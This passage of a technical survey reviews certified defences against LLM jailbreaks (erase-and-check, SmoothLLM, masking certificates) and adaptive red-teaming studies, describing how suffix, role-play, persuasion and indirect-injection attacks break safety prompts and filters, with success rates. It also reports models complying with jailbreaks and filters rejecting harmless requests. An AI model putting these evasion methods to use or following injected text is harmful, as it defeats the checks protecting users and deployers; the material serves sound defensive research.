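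The equilibrium argument adapts to this situation. Suppose the safest available prompt keeps the average reward at −c or higher on every input. Replacing 0 with −c in step 1 gives V ≥ −c, and step 2 then gives a reward of at least −c on every input. At an ε-equilibrium, the bound is −c − 2ε. An ideal search would therefore find a prompt as safe as the safest one available, but that prompt may not be very safe. If Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold for the model and inputs can be long enough, every prompt has an input on which the model behaves almost as badly as its harmful part, so the bound offers no real protection.

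The deployer can restore c = 0 with an ordinary program that returns a fixed refusal without calling the model. The guarantee comes from the program, not from the prompt. To be useful, the program must let some inputs through to the model, and attackers can try to disguise harmful requests as those inputs. A narrower claim may still be provable for a fixed model if S restricts what the attacker can change, for example to a few added or altered words.

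## Certificates that cover every attack in a defined set

For language models, a certificate usually covers a set S of harmful requests in which the attacker has added or altered a limited number of tokens. S is far too large to test every input, so the methods below relate each attack in S to how the system handles the same request with no attack, which the deployer can measure.

### Erase-and-check

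*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method of this kind for jailbreaks. The method relies on a safety filter, a model that labels each input harmful or harmless before the main model answers. A filter alone is easy to fool. An adapted version of GCG got every harmful request past one of the paper's filters by adding 20-token suffixes.

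Erase-and-check runs the filter several times. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole input.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the input if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 texts.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. At some point, the deletions remove exactly that suffix and leave P, so erase-and-check flags the input. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however the attacker found it. If the filter gives random answers, erase-and-check flags the attacked input at least as often as the filter flags P alone.

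The deployer can therefore calculate a certified rate without running any attacks. If the filter catches a given share of plain harmful requests, erase-and-check catches at least that share whatever suffix of up to d tokens an attacker adds. Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 filter caught 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained for the task, caught all 120 of the requests held back for testing, but it could still miss up to 2.5% of requests from the same source, at 95% confidence. The result combines two of the claims defined at the start, since it is universal over suffixes but only a rate over requests.

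### What wider coverage costs

Attackers can also insert their text into the middle of a request or scatter single tokens through it. The same proof works if the deletions include every way of removing the attacker's tokens, but the number of checks grows quickly. The table gives this number for an input of n tokens and for a 16-token request (the AdvBench average) with 20 tokens added.

| What the attacker adds | Texts to check | n = 36, d = 20 |
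|---|---|---|
| A suffix | d + 1 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 531 |
| Scattered tokens | Sum of C(n, j) for j from 0 to d | About 55 billion |

With DistilBERT on one GPU, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per input. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28 seconds for up to six. The Llama 2 filter was up to 40 times slower.

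Extra checks also cause more false alarms, because a single flag is enough to reject an input. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts, independently each time, 531 checks would reject 41% of harmless inputs. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless requests as well as whole ones. It then accepted 98% of harmless inputs even when checking for blocks of 30 tokens. But ChatGPT wrote these inputs, on subjects such as the life of Marie Curie, and few filters would mistake them for harmful requests. The borderline requests that Obidov and colleagues used on RPO would be a harder test.

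Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened texts. This caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes in under 0.03 seconds per input, but it gives no guarantee because the sample may omit the harmful prompt with the suffix removed.

### Voting over altered copies

Smoothing makes several randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and combines the results. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied it to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM* after finding that optimised attack strings often stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM alters a fixed share of the characters in each copy. A judge then decides which responses are jailbroken, and the system returns a response that matches the majority verdict.

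Let α be the probability that one altered copy produces a safe response. The alterations are independent, so the number of safe responses among N copies follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds if at least half of them are safe, which has probability

sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t).

With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the probability that at least five are safe is 99.4%. Voting reduces safety when α is low. With α = 0.3, ten copies produce a safe majority or a tie 15% of the time.

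To calculate α, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attack is a suffix that always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose the input has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defence changes M characters at random. The probability that exactly i of the changes fall in the suffix is

C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

and α is at least the sum of these probabilities for i ≥ k. (This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.) If the input has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defence changes 24, then on average ten changes fall in the suffix. With k = 8, α is at least 86%, and a vote over ten copies succeeds 99.9% of the time.

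This certificate is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a suffix fails after eight changes. Anyone can check whether a suffix has at most 20 tokens, but whether it fails after eight changes depends on the model's behaviour, which is what the deployer was trying to establish. An attacker can also search for suffixes that still work after more changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna with attacks from GCG and PAIR. Success rates declined gradually as more characters changed and did not drop to zero at any k. For GCG on Llama 2, one fitted curve was

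success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. The lower bound on α is then multiplied by 1 − ε. In the example above, ε = 5% lowers α to 82% and the success rate of the vote to 99.6%.

The new certificate is more realistic, but it depends on estimating ε from known attacks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The assumption also has to hold for each suffix, while the fitted curve describes an average over many suffixes. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives any alteration and the other 19 never do. The average survival rate is still 5%, but the vote always fails against that one suffix, so the defence stops only 95% of attacks instead of 99.6%.

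### Certificates that count changed tokens

Smoothing needs no assumptions about how attacks break if the certificate limits how many tokens the attacker may replace. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for safety filters in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. In the simpler of their two main versions, the system masks each token with probability β, another model fills in the masked tokens, and the filter checks the result.

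Let p be the probability that the filter flags a masked copy of the original harmful request. The attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masks happen to cover all d of those positions, and the copy then looks exactly as it would have without the attack. The remaining copies have a total probability of 1 − β^d. In the worst case, the filter flagged all of these before the attack and flags none of them afterwards. Therefore

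probability of a flag under attack ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

The guaranteed flag rate falls quickly as d rises. With β = 0.1 and a filter that flags every masked copy of the original, it is 10% after one replacement, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. A filter that required a majority of copies to be flagged would have no guarantee, so Chen and colleagues flag an input if its flag rate exceeds 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000.

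The certified radius is the largest number of replacements for which the guarantee holds. On 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the filter, it averaged 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random tokens swapped in instead. Filters built on smaller models averaged between 1.0 and 1.9. Across three of the filters, raising the threshold to 1% reduced the average radius with masking from 1.64 to 0.89, and raising it to 10% reduced the average to zero.

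Such a low threshold is only usable if the filter almost never flags harmless text. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing 100,000 altered copies of each harmless prompt in a set. When none of a prompt's copies were flagged, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 0.0046% at 99% confidence. They set the threshold on the same prompts, so the results don't show how often the filter would reject new ones. Running the system would also take a lot of computation. If an attacked request had a flag rate exactly at the threshold, the system would need to test about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of at least one flag. The certification experiments used a million copies per request and took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

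For short requests, a radius of two tokens is close to the largest possible. Changing the right few words makes a harmful request harmless, and a filter that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues marked the fewest tokens that would have to change in each request to make it harmless, and concluded that a correct filter could have an average radius of at most 2.12. They relied on their own judgment, without a second set of annotators. When they repeated each request five times to make it longer, this limit rose to 14.6, but the best certified radius was only 6.84.

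The same paper attacked several defences with full access to the model and the defence, using 20-token suffixes. Two were safety prompts: Self-reminder, written by hand, and PAT, tuned by an algorithm against attacks. When the suffixes were optimised against undefended Llama 3, the model refused 98% of requests with Self-reminder and 100% with PAT. When they were optimised against the defended model, it refused none with either prompt. Under these attacks, the four defences without randomness refused 0% of requests across three models, except for PAT's 2% on Llama 2. The judge only checked for stock refusal phrases, so it may have overstated the attacks' success.

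Defences that used random alterations still scored between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues don't believe these figures, because randomness can stop the search from finding attacks that still work. They point out that their own filter accepts a bomb request followed by an instruction not to answer. For the randomised defences, the failed attacks give an upper limit on robustness that is probably far too high, and the certificate gives a lower limit of about two tokens.

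### Why text is harder than images, and two certificates from 2026

Image classifiers have much better certificates of this kind. Adding Gaussian noise of size σ to an image gives the guarantee

probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where d is now the distance between the original and altered images and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the classifier is right on 99% of noisy copies, it keeps its majority for every change smaller than 2.3σ. Small changes leave the noisy copies of two images looking much alike. Text has no equivalent of a slightly changed pixel, and after one replacement the masked copies coincide only when the mask covers that token. A deployer could add continuous noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The image formula would then apply, but only to replacement tokens whose vectors lie close to the originals.

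*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps the discrete approach but fixes the number of tokens the filter sees. It separates tokens that carry meaning from structural ones, and each copy retains a random k of the N meaningful tokens. If the attacker has changed r of these, a copy contains none of the changes with probability

C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

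With 20 meaningful tokens and two changes, the chance that a copy contains neither changed token is 55% if it retains five tokens and 24% if it retains ten. By the same reasoning as for masking, a majority-vote certificate requires the filter to flag about 95% of unattacked copies when they retain five tokens, and is impossible when they retain ten or when the filter reads the whole input. The filter must therefore recognise a harmful request from a quarter of its meaningful tokens. The paper describes this trade-off and chooses k by testing different values on a validation set.

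*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a defence that disrupts the input and then tries to repair it. The defence works with closed models because it needs no access to their weights. The paper also gives a theoretical analysis intended to apply to smoothing defences in general. A repair step can overcome the limits of masking only if the proof uses more information about the filter. Chen and colleagues show that no better bound than theirs can be proved from p alone, because some filter with that value of p performs exactly as badly as the bound allows.

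### Where a safety prompt fits

These certificates cover the verdict of a filter or the output of a smoothed system, not the wording of a safety prompt. The wording still matters because it affects the measured rate that each certificate starts from. Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 filter and the filters in Chen and colleagues' tests were ordinary language models with a system prompt. The Llama 2 prompt tells the model to answer "not harmful" if a request is unclear or too short, presumably because the model receives many fragments during erase-and-check.

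A deployer could search for a better filter prompt without using an attacker. For suffixes of up to d tokens, the deployer would only need to measure how many plain harmful requests the filter flags and how many harmless inputs pass all the checks. The deployer would then freeze the prompt and test it on new requests. Suppose the filter always gives the same answer to the same text and flags all 299 harmful requests in the test. The deployer could then say with 95% confidence that erase-and-check would catch at least 99% of harmful requests from the same source, whatever suffix an attacker added within the limit.

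A frozen safety prompt for the main model can also sit inside a smoothed system. For each user message, the system would:

1. Make 50 copies and mask each token of the user's message with probability 0.5, leaving the safety prompt intact.
2. Run the model, with the safety prompt, on every copy.
3. Return a fixed refusal if the model refuses any copy. Otherwise, answer the original message.

Suppose the model refuses 85% of the masked copies of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces any two tokens, the model still refuses each copy with probability at least 0.85 − (1 − 0.5²) = 10%. The probability that it refuses none of the 50 copies is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The system therefore blocks each two-token variation of this request at least about 99.5% of the time, provided the attacker can't predict the masks.

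This guarantee makes the system reject more harmless requests. If the model refuses 1% of the masked copies of harmless requests, the system rejects 39% of those requests. It would reject only 5% if the model refused 0.1% of the copies. The deployer would also have to remeasure the 85% figure after any edit to the safety prompt, since new wording could change it.

Chen and colleagues also describe certifying the responses themselves, with a judge marking each one as safe or unsafe. If 85% of responses to masked copies were safe, the same calculation would guarantee only that at least 10% remained safe after two replacements. Such a bound is much less useful here than for a filter, because a filter can act on a rare warning, while a deployer needs nearly every response to be safe.

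### Objections to certified robustness

Real attackers need not stay inside the set. Erase-and-check covers attacks that add a few tokens to a harmful request the filter recognises. If the attacker rephrases the request, deleting tokens never recovers the original wording. A role-play script of several hundred tokens is also far longer than any practical d. The certificates based on replacements don't cover insertions or deletions, which shift every later token to a new position. Prompt injections fit poorly too, because the proof needs an original text that the filter would flag, and the line hidden in a CV may not be harmful in itself.

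Added words can also change whether a request is harmful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb instructions followed by "Do not answer this". Erase-and-check has to flag it, because deleting the last few words leaves a harmful request. The same rule can flag innocent questions such as "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", which becomes alarming without its last three words. A more accurate filter doesn't solve this, because the shortened question should be flagged.

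A large certified radius can mean that the filter ignores part of the input. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the system left the first ten tokens of an input intact and altered the rest, including space for a suffix. With masking, the certified radius grew from 3.87 tokens at β = 0.1 to 12.35 at β = 0.5, and became infinite at β = 1, where only the first ten tokens remain visible to the filter and later text cannot affect its decision.

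Chen and colleagues also warn that their guarantees do not show that a whole deployed system is safe. A filter may correctly flag every attack in S while the main model gives harmful help in response to an input outside S. Kumar and colleagues certify only that harmful inputs can't pass as harmless, reasoning that nobody would want a harmless request rejected. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, but a third party might well want to stop an agent from processing someone else's documents.

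### An audit with role-play and other readable attacks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) tested several of these defences in August 2026 on jailbreaks written in ordinary language, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. They collected 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open-weight models. The prompts were not adapted to any defence. The table shows the average share of prompts that succeeded, and the results for the two models that complied with any prompt when undefended.

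| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduces semantic smoothing, which replaces random character changes with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites. The method has no certificate, and a faithful paraphrase of a readable attack, such as a role-play, preserves the harmful request.

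The averages give a fair picture of how little these defences helped, but the smaller differences are hard to interpret. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, with a p-value of about 0.03, but they made 30 such comparisons, and about one would look that strong by chance. With erase-and-check, DeepSeek's rate rose from zero to 11%. A filter that only blocks inputs can't make the model behind it more compliant, so the increase must come from random variation or from the way the audit ran the defence. The audit also counts 91 successful jailbreaks as misses even though every shortened version was rated unsafe. The published algorithm blocks an input if any version is flagged, so the audit may have tested something slightly different.

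Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that none of this refutes the theorems. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, and the harmful meaning ran through the whole text, so no short deletion could isolate it. The model can also still understand a role-play after a tenth of its characters are changed, so SmoothLLM's formula gives an α near zero and no guarantee. Pratap and colleagues recommend that deployers write down a defence's assumptions and test them before relying on it. A published certificate makes this easier because its conditions are already explicit.

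The erase-and-check theorem holds for any source of harmful inputs, including complete role-play scripts as well as short, blunt requests. If a better filter caught 90% of the scripts from some source, erase-and-check would catch at least 90% of them with any suffix of up to d tokens added. A deployer could train the filter on readable attacks and rely on the certificate to cover optimised strings attached to them. The 90% would still be a measured rate for scripts from that source, and it would not apply if an attacker wrote a different kind of script.

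## Adaptive attacks and the limits of red-teaming

Certificates cover only attacks that add or change a few tokens. A deployer has to rely on red-teaming for role-plays, persuasion and instructions hidden in long documents. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its faults. Attackers who adapt their methods to a safety prompt have usually broken it. How much these breaks matter to a deployer depends on what the attackers could see, how long they tried and what they counted as a success.

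### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting scoring errors.

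Every attack repeats four steps: propose an input, score the result, select the best candidates and update. Attackers differ in how they propose inputs and what they need to know.

- **Gradient search** used the GCG algorithm, which in its standard form makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all.
- **Reinforcement learning** trained a language model without safety training to write attacks. The attacker read the methods section of the paper on the defence. It then had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions per request.
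- **Evolutionary search** had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts, while another model graded the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part.

Three of the 12 defences were safety prompts. Another three trained the model on attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, failed on 2% of a benchmark's fixed injections but 96% of the time against the search. Four were filters, of which three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. The last two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

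The team left out agents that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection against such an agent will fail because it arrives too late to change the plan. These designs work only for some tasks, but because they were left out, the study does not show that every possible defence breaks.

### What happened to the safety prompts

Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, the searched suffix described earlier, and gradient search succeeded on 96%. The gradient-search result is more surprising because the same algorithm, GCG, succeeded on only 1% of requests to Vicuna when RPO's creators tested it against the finished suffix. The two tests used different requests and possibly different models, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the original test was probably too weak.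 The reinforcement-learning attacks were written in ordinary prose, such as a request presented as part of a work of fiction.

RPO may block most individual tries even though the attack broke 98% of requests, because the attacker had up to 160 tries at each request. If the tries were independent, a 2.4% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 98%. But RPO evidently doesn't stop someone who can keep trying.

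The other two prompts are meant to stop injections. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The team tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attack, followed by the share of scenarios in which the search found a successful attack.

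| Model | No safety prompt | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

On the first three models, the prompts did not even make the attack harder to carry out. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a safety prompt and 14 with either one.

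GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting cut the share of broken scenarios from 75% to 47% and raised the median number of queries from 58 to about 74. The team concludes that the prompts add no robustness, and expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. The first claim does not fit these figures very well, and the second is a prediction. But the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

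Spotlighting may also backfire. The human contest tested it on one scenario with six model configurations, and the share of submissions that succeeded rose with spotlighting for four of them. The share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. These rates are rough because participants varied widely in skill and effort, but they don't show a reliable benefit.

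### Are these attackers realistic?

The team deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence works, regardless of how much computation an attack needs. Some attacks also used access that customers of a closed chatbot don't have. Gradient search needs the model's weights, and the reinforcement-learning attack on RPO used the model's token probabilities as part of its score. A deployer of a closed chatbot can therefore put less emphasis on the RPO figures.

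The evolutionary search is closer to a real threat. It used the target's replies and actions, and anyone with an account can make 14 queries. An attacker who plants an injection in an email usually can't see how the victim's agent responds, but can often practise on their own account with the same product. Keeping the defence secret helps only a little. Against MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence and in 95% with full information.

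In other respects the tests were too easy on the defences. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contestants attempted, the search broke 69% and the contestants together broke all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds took part and the search had one run. Still, the best contestant who tried all 29 broke 75%. But the tests left out rate limits and account bans, which can stop a real attacker from making hundreds of attempts.

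### Studies that change one factor

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack against each of eight defences and bypassed them all, with success rates consistently above 50%.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. They used three attack algorithms to optimise injections that would make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. Each algorithm ran first against the undefended model, then against the model with each of eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and defence, the adapted injections worked at least as well as those built for the undefended model. In the other eight, they worked less well. Shi and colleagues suspect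 that some defences give the attacker confusing feedback without making the model any safer. A deployer should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the worse result.

One safety prompt that held up fairly well was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It cut the success rate of an adaptive TAP attack on Gemini 2.0 from 100% without a defence to 10.8%. Similar advice placed before the untrusted text had little effect on attacks built for the undefended model. The warning may work because it forbids one specific kind of action, which is easier to recognise than harmful help in general. It would also hinder a user who wants the agent to share private data with someone they trust. The 10.8% is the share of new conversations in which a single injection worked, so an attacker who reached 1,000 users with it could expect about 108 leaks.

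Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often the best injection from each algorithm succeeded on Gemini 2.0 and on Gemini 2.5, with new attacks optimised for each model.

| Attack | Email tool | Calendar tool |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, in which one model improves another's attacks | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
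| Beam search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the improvement in Gemini 2.5 if they had tested it only with old injections. Across 1,799 prompts, injections optimised for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 lowered TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%, so the warning still helped after training.

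*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, varied the number of rounds in an attack. In 21 scenarios, an attacking model read the defender's replies and changed its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first message, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds.

Some of that increase would occur without adaptation. If each message independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 messages would succeed 14% of the time. Comparing 15 adaptive rounds with 15 separate first messages would show how much the attacker gained by reading the replies. Either way, a deployer who tested only one message per scenario would have missed nearly all of these failures.

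### Results on current models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The study is from June 2026 and was later extended to a newer model. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attacks. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. H4RM3L is a set of six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates. A dash means Franco did not run the attack.

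| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L (fixed disguises) | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

Fixed disguises hardly work on these models any more, but attacks that adapt to refusals still work, and they work quickly. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps. PAIR covered only some categories of request.

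Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust overall, and persuasion worked 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from the newer attacking model that Franco used for Fable 5.1, and Franco treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. The tests also left out system prompts, output filters and monitoring, any of which would probably have reduced these rates. Even so, a deployer who has frozen a safety prompt can't assume that old test results still apply after the developer updates the model.

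These tests also found specific faults that a developer can fix. TAP succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety requests against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1. Psychological manipulation became the worst subcategory in Fable 5.1, with 45.6% of TAP and PAP attacks succeeding.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) sends 264 harmful requests to each of eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised by known single-message attacks. Across the 11 attacks analysed, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smaller models, whose rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The five larger models therefore averaged roughly no change, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

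That could be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues offer other explanations. A model may fail to understand the disguised request, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests in the same format. Their judge models also tended to label safe responses as unsafe. The benchmark's attack set is secret so that developers can't train on it. The benchmark is useful for repeating the same test on many models or after each update, but it does not include attackers who adapt.

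### Why a search can share its attacker's blind spots

If the proposer and the attacker in an automatic search have the same blind spots, a different attacker may break the final prompt easily.

The attacker and the proposer often have the same blind spots, because they may be the same model or have learned from much the same text. A trick that neither knows well is unlikely to appear in an attack, and the proposer is unlikely to think of guarding against it. Jain and colleagues found that three leading models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them did alone. An attacker with safety training may also refuse to write some attacks, which is why Franco chose one without it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, for example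 by bringing in outside partners.

Testing with a narrow range of attack methods can also miss vulnerabilities. If Google had tested Gemini 2.5 only with beam search, it would have found no successful attack on the calendar tool, even though TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. Running more beam search attacks would not have revealed this.

When the judge wrongly passes a harmful response, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and the proposer receives no report of it. In Franco's manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that assessed only the opening would count these as safe. Using a different judge for the final test would help catch such errors.

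The measured success rate also depends on the attacker's query budget. In the tests of Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, half of the successful searches needed more than 73 queries, so an attacker that stopped at 73 would have reported a success rate of about 24% instead of 47%. Progress can also be sudden. When the reinforcement-learning attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* faced Data Sentinel, the other defence with a hidden check, its first attempts all failed, and a tester who stopped early would have seen only failures. Partway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

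A search can also select prompts that merely confuse the attacker it was run against, as some of Google's defences seem to have done. Training against a varied set of attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, should reduce the problem, but the *DARWIN* results show that a defence tuned to one attacker can do badly against another.

### What an attack success rate counts

It is tempting to put all these results in one ranking, but the percentages measure different things.

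| Test | What a 10% attack success rate would mean |
|---|---|
| Search in *The Attacker Moves Second* | The attacker broke 10% of scenarios, with up to 800 queries each |
| Human contest in the same study | 10% of submissions worked |
| Shi and colleagues | The best single injection worked in 10% of new conversations |
| Jain and colleagues | 10% of attacks succeeded within 15 rounds |
| Franco, TAP | One tree search per request broke 10% of requests |
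| Maple and colleagues | 10% of responses to single-message attacks were unsafe |

Chouldechova and colleagues say a comparison is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each measured rate is a valid estimate of its own quantity. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A larger sample would not fix such a study. They ask for a threat model that also states which harmful goals the test samples from, so that the underlying quantity is explicit.

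Attack success rates can be hard to compare even within one study. Franco's results for Opus 4.8 measure TAP per request, but count each of six fixed disguises separately. The reported rates are 8.52% for TAP and 0.17% for the disguises, a 50-fold difference. If the 80 successes with disguises all came from different requests, the disguises worked on 1.0% of requests, and TAP's rate is only about eight times as high. TAP also makes several attempts at each request.

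The judging rule can change which model ranks as more robust. With TAP and PAP combined, Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 if four of the five judges must agree (8.19% against 5.76%), but Opus 4.8 is slightly less robust if one judge is enough (10.39% against 9.91%).

Refusals also complicate the comparison between models. Fable 5 gave no response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attacks that did get a response, TAP succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came mostly from declining to answer, as Franco concludes, but declining to answer an attack is still a successful defence. The success rates among answered attacks are also not directly comparable, because the two models answered different sets of requests. It would be more useful to compare how often each model declines harmless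 requests.

### Measuring the effort a break takes

A red team can't rule out a successful attack, but it can measure how hard one is to find. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the filters that Anthropic puts around its models. In the final system, a classifier that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier that uses more. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

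Paid red-teamers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
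| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Red-teamers found one vulnerability in the final system. It took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours of red-teaming in total. No strategy answered all eight questions at that level of detail. These results are impressive, but the evidence that the final system is better than its predecessors is weaker than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

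According to a footnote in the same paper, the paid red-teamers also made 569,000 attempts against the system with two classifiers in sequence, without finding a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The result therefore depends heavily on who is attacking, and the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort without a description of the attackers' skills and tools.

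The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long experts take to jailbreak them. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). But for requests related to biological misuse, the time needed grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

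An increase in jailbreak time from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a real improvement, but it would not show up in the success rate if that were 100% in both cases. The improvement may not extend to other topics. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models were not much more resistant, and Davies attributes the gains to the work that developers put into safeguards. A deployer should therefore measure the effort needed to jailbreak a model separately for each kind of harm that matters.

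### From hours to a risk estimate

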